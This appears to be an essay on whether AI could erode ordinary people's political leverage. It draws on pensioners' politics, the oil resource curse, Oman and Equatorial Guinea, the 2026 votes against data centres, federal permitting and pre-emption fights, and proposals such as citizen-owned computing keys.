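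Politicians have opposed or reversed cuts to retirement benefits without pensioners having to strike. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed sharp cuts to the pensions of people who retired early. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing them. In 2024 Britain's government took a winter heating payment of £200 or £300 away from about 10 million pensioners. Its popularity collapsed, it did badly in local elections the following May, and in June it restored the payment to most of those pensioners.

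People who worry about disempowerment can reply that pensioners have other kinds of leverage. Many own houses and shares, paid taxes for decades, and have children who still work.

Wealth can't explain much of Campbell's evidence, since pensioners with the least money fought hardest for their pensions. Past contributions matter to public opinion, but they give pensioners little legal protection. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the US deported him because he had once been a communist, and it stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1960, ruling that workers have no contractual right to their benefits and that Congress may change them. Americans who can vote have kept Congress from using that power against them.

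The point about working relatives is much stronger. Without public pensions, many workers would have to support their parents, and most expect to need a pension themselves one day. A government that cuts pensions therefore also angers people whose work it needs. If AI took over everyone's work, the whole population would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers to defend them.

Comparing pensioners with children partly separates the effect of votes from that of usefulness, because pensioners can vote and children can't. The US federal government spends several times as much on each older person as on each child, though state and local spending on schools narrows the gap. A government that cared only about future workers would favour children, who have forty years of taxes ahead of them, so this suggests that votes matter a lot. It doesn't show how well votes would protect people who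 had no other leverage.

Voters sometimes lose when their government depends on someone else. Between 2010 and 2018, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign lenders demanded it. Pensioners could vote and protested loudly, but the government needed the loans. Governments that come to depend on a few AI companies might feel similar pressure, even if they still fear their voters.

### How much do average citizens influence policy now?

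Some political scientists doubt that ordinary people have much influence to lose. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examines 1,779 survey questions put to Americans between 1981 and 2002 about possible changes in national policy. It compares the answers of people on middle incomes with those of people richer than 90% of the population and with the positions of powerful interest groups, then checks whether the government made each change within four years.

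Gilens and Page found that the opinion of the average citizen had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for what rich people and interest groups wanted. Average citizens often got their way, so their opinion seemed to matter when considered on its own. But they apparently got their way only because richer people wanted the same thing.

Other researchers have disputed this result. Middle-income and rich Americans agreed so often that their influence is hard to separate statistically. Omar Bashir showed in 2015, using simulated data, that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of these, and the middle on 47 per cent.

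That looks nearly even, but many of those disagreements were small. In an earlier book, Gilens found that when the two groups' support for a policy differed by at least ten percentage points, the views of the rich still predicted what happened, but those of the middle did not. Average Americans probably have some influence of their own and the rich probably have more, but we can't tell how much from these data.

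If Gilens and Page are right, the government mostly ignored the Americans in their study even though they were useful workers, taxpayers and voters. Being needed would then give people much less political influence than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, so they would have less to lose to AI.

But if average citizens mostly get what they want because richer people want it too, they depend on that agreement continuing. The "rich" in this study were mainly well-paid professionals, who also worked for a living and feared losing their jobs. AI might separate the interests of people who own a lot of capital from those of everyone else, which could shrink the overlap that has protected average citizens.

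### What oil money does to a government

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. If governments serve people because they need their taxes, rentier states should serve their people badly. Researchers use the term "resource curse" for the harm that wealth like oil seems to do to a country. According to Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, the term first appeared in print in 1993.

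In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, buy people's support and pay for a larger police force. Oil income may also make a country richer without moving many people into the factories and offices where they could organise.

Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when drillers struck oil there in 1938, so we can learn very little about those effects by comparing it with Denmark.

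In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies covered too few years and ignored lasting differences between countries. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. In a 2008 draft, they had also reported that such reliance didn't make transitions to democracy less complete.

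Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so rulers could not live on it.

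Menaldo remained unconvinced, arguing in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that the causation runs the other way, because weak governments that struggle to collect taxes are more eager to develop oil. This is plausible for some countries, but it doesn't easily explain why the link would appear around 1980.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether the profits from AI go to governments or companies. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble Saudi Arabia after nationalisation. If private companies kept most of the profits, the government would still need outside money, but it might come to depend on the companies instead of its citizens.

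The research also offers better evidence that oil keeps dictators in power than that it brings down established democracies, which is the more relevant danger for people in rich democracies. Venezuela is still a warning, although it depended on oil and held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy decayed. In 2024 President Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won re-election, although tallies from most polling stations showed that he had lost by about two to one. He stayed in office because the army supported him.

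### Does it help to be a democracy first?

Norway became independent in 1905 and was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It saved much of the oil revenue in a fund that had grown to more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

Wiens argues that oil's effect on a government could depend on whether the oil arrives before or after rulers accept limits on their power. Rulers accept such limits when they need something from citizens, such as taxes, and the limits then make it harder to govern without citizens' consent. If oil arrives after the limits are firmly in place, people can use them to control how the government spends the money. If it arrives before, the ruler has no reason to accept limits. Telling such a ruler to set up an independent budget office is therefore likely to be futile, because the ruler would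 lose by the reform.

This is encouraging for countries that are democratic now, but Norway's government never stopped needing Norwegians. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its revenue, and the rest includes heavy taxes on people who work. Norway shows that a strong democracy can survive when a large part of its government's income doesn't depend on its people, but not what would happen if nearly all of that income were like that.

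Wiens also explains why the number of people a ruler relies on matters. If a ruler has £1 billion to spend on staying in power and needs the support of 1,000 people, he can give each of them £1 million. If he needs a million people, he can give them only £1,000 each, and it may be cheaper to win them over with a hospital that everyone can use. Public services are partly a way to win the support of people who are too numerous to bribe. If AI let a ruler manage with fewer supporters, he would have less reason to build the hospital.

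### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Not every dictator with oil money neglects his people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both were very poor in 1970, and each has had a single autocrat for most of the time since.

Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman built public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while President Obiang's small circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think the outcomes differed because the rulers faced different threats. A rebellion was already under way in southern Oman when Qaboos took power in 1970, so he had good reason to win people over.

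Sultan Qaboos gave Omanis better hospitals to keep them from joining the rebels, not because he needed their taxes. This is the kind of residual leverage sceptics hope for, since it doesn't depend on anyone having a job. But Qaboos chose what to give and remained an absolute ruler until he died in 2020. His people gained far more in health than in influence, and gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence.

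In an older example, Peru began to earn huge sums in the 1840s from guano, seabird droppings that European farmers bought as fertiliser. In the mid-1850s the government abolished a tax that Indigenous Peruvians had paid since colonial times. It also abolished slavery and used guano money to compensate the slave owners. Ramón Castilla announced both measures while fighting a civil war, when he needed supporters. Income that frees a ruler from taxing people can lead him to treat them better, provided that he still needs supporters against a rival.

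### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and affect whether those in power stay there. Once AI does the work, governments and companies will earn nothing by educating people or keeping them healthy, so by default they will stop investing in them.

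Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold if governments come to rely on revenue from AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, which provides about 75 per cent of Saudi revenue. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This reliance is useful to track, although revenue is only one of the reasons a government needs people.

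They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. They also doubt that fear will keep rulers serving their people, as it did in Oman. A ruler who makes concessions out of fear can take them back later, and AI surveillance and drones may leave him with nothing to fear. They therefore think countries need to be democratic before the curse takes hold, and they want to develop AI that keeps people economically useful.

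In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. Another thought that Drago and Laine put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter economically.

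That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. In this version, someone takes away people's political protection, and their economic weakness makes that easier. Brazil's illiterate voters and America's pensioners suggest that a government can serve people who bring in little money for as long as they affect who stays in power. Drago and Laine name both money and political influence as reasons governments serve people, but most of their essay is about money.

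### Would a tax on AI help?

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also uses the comparison with oil. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and charge for the use of their models. If someone bought $1 of AI output, the company would pay the government perhaps 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, and governments would collect it where people use the AI, so that countries without their own AI companies could still raise money.

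Their account of rentier states is too simple. They say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because those governments have no incentive to look after them. The claim about poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia and of Oman, as Oman's child mortality figures show. The error matters because someone designing a policy would want to understand how Oman differs from Equatorial Guinea.

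A token tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would do little to make a government need its people. Suppose a government pays a woman with no job £1,000 a month. Even if she spends all of it on AI services with a 10 per cent tax, the government gets back only about £91, so she still costs it money. The tax could help people a great deal if they had enough political power to decide how to spend the revenue.

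### Oil states still need people

The comparison with oil may make the future look too safe, because every oil state has needed people to drill the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace. Even in Equatorial Guinea, the president has to keep his soldiers and officials loyal. AI and robots might eventually replace them too, and we cannot learn from oil states how a ruler would behave then.

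In another respect, the comparison may overstate the danger. Oil states sell most of their oil abroad, so they don't need their own citizens as customers. AI companies sell to people and businesses at home, at least for now, and would lose sales if those customers had no money. Drago and Laine expect the need for citizens as customers to fade as companies and governments trade more with one another.

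The Gulf states also show that a group's influence can depend little on how much work it does. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but they can't vote and the government can deport them. Qatari citizens do a small share of the work and receive free health care, free education and often well-paid government jobs.

| Group | Did those in power need their work? | Could they vote in meaningful elections? | How they fared |
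|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers in the US South around 1900 | Yes | Rarely | Worse schools and little legal protection |
| Migrant workers in Qatar | Yes | No | Low pay and few rights |
| American pensioners | Mostly not | Yes | Secure pensions and health care |
| Citizens of Oman after 1970 | Not much | No | Much better health, but little political power |
| Citizens of Equatorial Guinea | Not much | No | Mostly poor, with little political power |

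Among these groups, having useful work was a poor predictor of how well people fared. These cases are hand-picked, though, and the two groups of needed workers were unusually easy to control. Qatar needs builders, but it can replace any one of them with another from Nepal or Bangladesh, which is the weakness Mohseni's model describes.

People who live on a state's generosity can lose their political rights quickly, which makes Qatar a risky model for a world in which AI does the migrants' work and everyone else lives like a Qatari citizen. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait shares oil money among its citizens, so each additional citizen costs the state money. Since the dissolution, the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship,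 many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage.

Bahrain may be the closest we have to a test of what happens when a ruler's guards don't depend on the people they control. Its monarchy had long recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad, including Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. In early 2011 more than 100,000 people joined the largest protests, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. That turnout, equal to over a sixth of the citizens, was many times the average in the decades when nonviolent protest was successful. Oil workers and teachers also went on strike.

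In Tunisia and Egypt that winter, generals had declined to fire on the crowds to save their presidents. Bahrain's forces did fire, and about 1,500 soldiers and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates arrived to support the government. The monarchy survived. The foreign recruits in Bahrain's own forces had no relatives in the crowd, and robots would have none either. But foreign recruitment was only one reason the forces stayed loyal, because Bahrain was also divided between a Sunni ruling family and a mostly Shia population.

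## What does the backlash of 2025 and 2026 show?

Elected governments in 2026 still need their citizens' votes, taxes and work far more than Bahrain's monarchy needed the people who protested in 2011. Recent fights over AI therefore show what people can win while they still have nearly all their leverage. In the United States, people have won most often against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

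### Forty wins out of forty-one

Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Of the 41 ballot measures, 13 would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, according to a breakdown from the election site Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions on construction. Nine of the 41 had no legal force.

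| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval and financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |
| Rezoning and other steps towards building | 6 | Failed |
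| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Failed |

A score of 40 out of 41 exaggerates the opposition a little, since people tend to organise ballots where there is already a dispute. But opposition is widespread. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and 71 per cent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

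These voters had power because local governments in America control land use. In Conneaut, Ohio, they banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer now has to win a public vote before spending more than $450 million on a data centre at one particular site.

The company needs a permit, and voters can stop officials from granting it. Nobody had to strike to get the bans passed, and a town of pensioners could have passed them too. This kind of leverage could therefore survive the loss of human labour, provided that officials and courts still enforced the vote.

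Opponents have also won in court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing.

However, a company that needs land rarely needs it in a particular town. If Conneaut turns it away, it can try the next county, much as an employer can turn to another group of workers in Mohseni's bargaining model. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion in the two years to March 2025. Opposition has grown a lot since then, but so has the industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, much of it on data centres.

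A moratorium over a larger area would leave companies fewer places to build, but it is harder to pass. Maine's legislature voted for a statewide pause on large data centres in April 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, a town that needed the jobs. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in Congress for a national moratorium, but it did not advance.

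### Congress moves the other way

On 3 December, a month after the ballots, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It deals mainly with permits for power lines, pipelines and power stations. But Blum (2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, because electricity is the biggest obstacle to opening new AI infrastructure.

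Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) explains how the law weakens opponents of a project. They used to have up to six years to challenge the project's federal environmental review, and a judge who found a flaw could cancel the approval. Now they have 150 days and can sue only if they raised the problem during the public comment period. If they win, the judge can only send the review back for correction, and building can continue in the meantime.

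Lawsuits had mattered because they took so long. Joule Post cites Breakthrough Institute research on appeals court cases between 2013 and 2022, in which federal agencies won 71 per cent of the challenges to energy projects. The litigation still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Opponents could therefore hurt a developer even when they were likely to lose, and Congress has now removed much of that threat.

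This loss of leverage had nothing to do with automation. People are as useful to the economy as they were in November, but they have fewer ways to hold up a project. Any legislature could reduce people's leverage this way, and the dependence claim leaves that out.

The law does address one of the voters' complaints by directing federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they require. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The estimate covers a decade, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

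The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) dismisses these as "token ratepayer protections" in exchange for faster expansion. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, also objects that the law overrides some of the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies. For example, Joule Post notes that states now need clear and convincing evidence to refuse a project on water-quality grounds. But the November bans rest mostly on local control of land, which is separate from the federal reviews that the law shortens.

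Congress did this so soon after the election partly because the old Congress was still sitting. Democrats had just won the House, but the new members would not take their seats until January, and Blum reports that any version of the bill was less likely to pass after that. The law also had supporters outside the AI industry, including solar and wind companies that need new power lines. Unions praised it too, as we would expect from the split within American labour. 46 House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats voted for it. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* that two Oregon senators delayed a key Senate vote by a night because they wanted to keep data centres off public land.

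Voters who opposed data centres won nearly everywhere they could vote on them directly. They lost in Congress, where the question was tied to cheaper electricity, clean power and construction jobs.

### Who gets to regulate AI?

The fight over AI rules has gone better for the industry's opponents. Technology companies want federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws so that they face one set of rules instead of fifty. State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

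In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Public anger helped defeat it, but it failed mainly because it divided the people in power. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did many state attorneys general, who would have lost some of their authority. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that stops companies from copying musicians' voices.

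Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to fight state AI laws through a special task force. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for any state whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

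Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then proposed a compromise in a draft bill in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed. In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

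In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. It would still have stopped states from adding new duties on matters such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Connecticut had meanwhile passed its own broad AI law, which its governor signed in May despite the industry group's request for a veto.

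By early December, then, states could still regulate AI, thanks partly to elections and partly to the division of power between Washington and the states. Governors who resist pre-emption are partly defending their own jobs, and they would have a reason to do so even if no voter had work. The dependence claim largely leaves out this kind of rivalry among powerful people, which could protect everyone else for as long as the rivals disagree. The rivalry would protect people much less if governors came to depend on AI companies for revenue.

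### What did the industry's money buy?

AI companies and their investors have put a lot of money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, so the industry is divided as well.

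This spending had not produced a national standard by December 2026, and Broadband Breakfast says the campaign for one is entering the new Congress "after a run of setbacks".

Sherrod Brown's last two Senate races in Ohio show how hard it is to judge what such spending achieves. In 2024 a fund financed by cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against him, and he lost his seat. In 2026 he won Ohio's other seat after making data centres a central theme of his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, so Brown might have lost the first race and won the second regardless of the spending.

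Money can also influence legislation in ways that don't show up in election results. A legislator who fears a $10 million advertising campaign may quietly drop a bill, and nobody would count that as a victory for the industry.

### Musicians against the British government

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Only about 3 per cent of people who answered its online consultation supported the plan. Paul McCartney, Elton John and much of the publishing and music industries campaigned against it.

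The unelected House of Lords took up their cause and voted repeatedly in the first half of 2025 to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The elected House of Commons rejected this each time, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June without the requirement. But the government had to promise a report on the issue. When it published the report in March 2026, it said it no longer had a preferred option, and existing copyright law stayed in place.

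The artists had fame, allies in a chamber that could delay a bill, and ownership of existing songs and books, and they won this partial victory without withholding work. An AI company may want the Beatles' recordings even if it never needs another human musician. Such property gives its owners leverage that remains when their labor is no longer needed, but most people own very little of it.

It also depends on the limits of each country's jurisdiction. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but in 2025 it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

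### What do politicians say about AI and work?

Copyright is prominent in other countries' debates too. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched in many languages for terms related to AI and automation, which produced 19,411 candidates, and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work. The model also labelled whether each speech treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it favoured. On 538 speeches that a person had also labelled, the model's relevance labels matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

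The share of speeches about AI and work nearly tripled, from roughly one in 520 in 2023 to one in 175 in early 2026.

Most of the responses politicians proposed (55.2 per cent) supported AI adoption and investment. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation, which includes unemployment insurance and basic income, only 2.3 per cent. This counts against the expectation that the state will share out the gains from AI, though few workers had lost their jobs to AI when these politicians spoke.

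Parties differed mainly in how they described the problem. Radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and they were the only group that mostly wanted restrictions. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties spoke of opportunity in more than four-fifths of theirs. Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions, called AI a threat about as often as an opportunity but leaned towards adoption. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

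Several studies have found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. But in parliament these parties talk about AI much as the mainstream right does, so a worker who votes for one out of anger at automation may help elect someone who wants to speed it up.

Chueri and Törnberg also looked at what the calls for regulation were about. The largest topic, at 36.1 per cent, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Only 13 per cent of the calls, or about 3 per cent of all the responses politicians proposed, concerned management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less reliable than the main results, but they suggest that legislators rarely discuss keeping people in charge of decisions at work.

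The data cover speeches, not laws, and stop seven months before the American midterms. Politicians may talk very differently once more of their voters have lost work to AI.

### What do threatened workers want?

We might expect people who fear for their jobs to ask for rules on AI or for money. Chueri and Törnberg cite surveys in which people do want governments to slow technological change, regulate it or protect existing jobs. They suggest that parties may be offering less than an uneasy public wants, but they can't prove this because the surveys and speeches they compare come from different countries and years.

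*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that some people would prefer to tear down the political system. The campaign group More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for the study. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

Jacobs sorted workers by what they value most about their jobs. For 26 per cent it was pay and benefits, for a third the work itself, for 23 per cent the people around them and for 17 per cent status. These shares were similar for rich and poor workers, and for office and manual workers.

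The people who work mainly for money were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. They were also the strongest supporters of both redistribution and dismantling existing political institutions. A government therefore can't assume that someone who wants a larger welfare state also wants to preserve the institutions that would run it.

People who value their work for other reasons started out less hostile. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, this group's pessimism and belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply. These are correlations from a single survey, so we can't tell whether fear of AI made people distrust politics or the other way round. The most detailed political questions were also asked only in Britain.

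Money may not be enough to calm workers. Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their jobs. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would accept slightly less, with the amount falling by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. This is possibly because people who expect to lose their jobs anyway have less reason to hold out for more money, which would be a small sign that workers lose leverage before they lose their jobs.

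The crude formula from earlier, motive times leverage, counts all resistance as working against disempowerment. But angry voters could use their leverage to weaken the courts and regulators that would have to enforce any limit on AI. A large backlash could then speed up disempowerment even while people still have plenty of power.

### Stopping a building is different from keeping a decision

Banning data centres doesn't stop a town's own council from using AI to decide who gets housing, because the software would run just as well from a data centre in another state. Voters' complaints about data centres also tend to concern electricity, water, noise and land. A company could address most of these by paying for its own power and building somewhere remote, without giving anyone more say over what AI does.

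Bans on data centres could indirectly slow the loss of human influence. AI systems need computing power, so if enough places refused to host data centres, AI would become more expensive and might replace people more slowly. But far more than a few dozen towns would have to refuse, and companies could still build abroad.

California's legislature has passed bills that directly restrict automated decisions. Since January 2025, a doctor or another qualified health professional, rather than an algorithm, has had to make any decision by an insurer there to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The state's medical association sponsored that law. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or sack people.

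The doctors wanted to protect a decision that belonged to their profession, and California can't run its hospitals without them. That fits the dependence claim, but two bills are too few to prove much, and the second would have affected many more employers.

### The same victories, read two ways

Sceptics can see most of this as the balancing loop they predicted. AI companies expanded, people objected, and within about two years voters had banned data centres in towns across several states and helped elect a Congress less friendly to the companies. Most of these voters acted before AI had taken their jobs, as Jedlička would expect. Their victories came mainly from votes, permits, property and quarrels among politicians. If these were the sources of people's power, losing their value as workers might matter less.

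People who worry about disempowerment can reply that the backlash happened while human leverage was almost intact. Every ban relied on clerks to count the votes and on officials and judges to enforce the result. Politicians who ignored the voters would still have needed those voters' work to keep the country running. Worried people would also expect a backlash to succeed under these conditions, so its success gives us little reason to prefer either view. Suppose a sceptic would have given a backlash like this an 80 per cent chance, and a worried person 70 per cent. Someone who began undecided between them should now be only about 53 per cent confident that the sceptic is right.

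We may learn more from the backlash's failures than from its victories. Opponents of data centres had nearly all their leverage and the polls on their side, yet they could not stop Congress from speeding up construction, and almost none of their victories gave people more control over what AI decides. Those who worry about disempowerment can't blame this on automation, since people had not yet lost the power to do better. But the sceptics' case depends on the same voters winning much harder fights later, against a richer industry.

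## Could people gain new leverage to replace their labour?

The voters who banned data centres in 2026 used leverage they already had. Sceptics can also argue that the source of leverage changes over time. Landlords once dominated Europe because everyone needed land, and factory workers gained power because employers needed them. If AI makes work worthless, people might gain something else that companies and governments need.

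To replace the leverage their labour gives them, people would need something that they could withhold, that a company or government would miss, and that the company or government couldn't just take.

Labour does unusually well on the last point. A tax clerk can withhold her work by staying at home, without any help from a court. A brutal state can force people to work, but it needs guards to do so, and it will struggle to make people do skilled work well. A share certificate, by contrast, is worth nothing unless a court or a company recognises it.

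### Owning the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that humans can lose their wages and still keep control of the economy, because they will own the companies and the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, he expects competition to keep those wages low, since anyone with computer chips can run more copies. Suppose an AI worker costs £2 an hour to run and can earn £10. People will add copies until the wage falls to about £2, leaving the AI nothing to save. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

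One critic objects that the same reasoning would prove monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, because humans would breed until they were living at subsistence. Machines that save nothing could still use up the land and electricity. Davidson answers that people would have the money to spend, so companies would produce what people want, whereas nobody in the human economy makes things for monkeys to buy.

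Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own around nine-tenths of shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. He therefore thinks automation points strongly towards a few people holding economic power, but not towards everyone being disempowered. He thinks all humans could still lose power even if developers make AI do what its owners want, but he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

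That is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control. But it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares, and the dependence claim is mainly about them.

Davidson also suggests a way to spread ownership. A government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a lump sum, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government deciding each year to keep paying them.

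Alaska's experience suggests that a public dividend may be safer if the constitution protects it. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. He could not have spent the fund's principal, because the state constitution protects it.

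But savings in a person's own name aren't safe either. In 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or stop earning a state pension. Nearly all moved their savings. Hungary held competitive elections and belonged to the European Union, and most of these people were still working.

Kulveit argues similarly, in his reply to Davidson, that property and taxes both rely on the state, so the state becomes "more load-bearing" when people live on them. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that theft does more harm to people who can't earn. A worker on £30,000 a year who loses £20,000 of savings can rebuild them. Someone who lives on a 4 per cent return from £750,000 has the same income, but would have nothing if she lost the £750,000.

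Endowments could even make a government less dependent on its citizens. In the game described earlier, an endowment would give the government more to take, so the same amount of support would protect people less. But an endowment might also make people fight harder, as Social Security did for American pensioners.

Small shareholders also have little to withhold. They can vote to sack a company's directors, but if they sell their shares in protest, someone else buys them and the company keeps its money. Kulveit doubts that nominal owners will stay in control at all. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king now has very little say in what happens to it. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power peacefully, since one was executed and another was deposed. That objection is fair, and it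 suggests that the owners of AI companies could keep control until someone strong enough forces them out, but that wouldn't help people who own very little.

### A share of the computers

*Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a government that distributes wealth could later withhold it, and therefore proposes that states distribute power as well. Each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. This is meant to give citizens leverage like that of workers who can refuse to work.

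This proposal comes closest to replacing labour as a source of leverage, because computers would be doing the work. Companies and ministries would have to rent computing power from citizens, much as they hire staff today. If the keys covered 60 per cent of a country's AI chips and half of the citizens refused to lease theirs, the country would lose 30 per cent of its AI computing power until they changed their minds.

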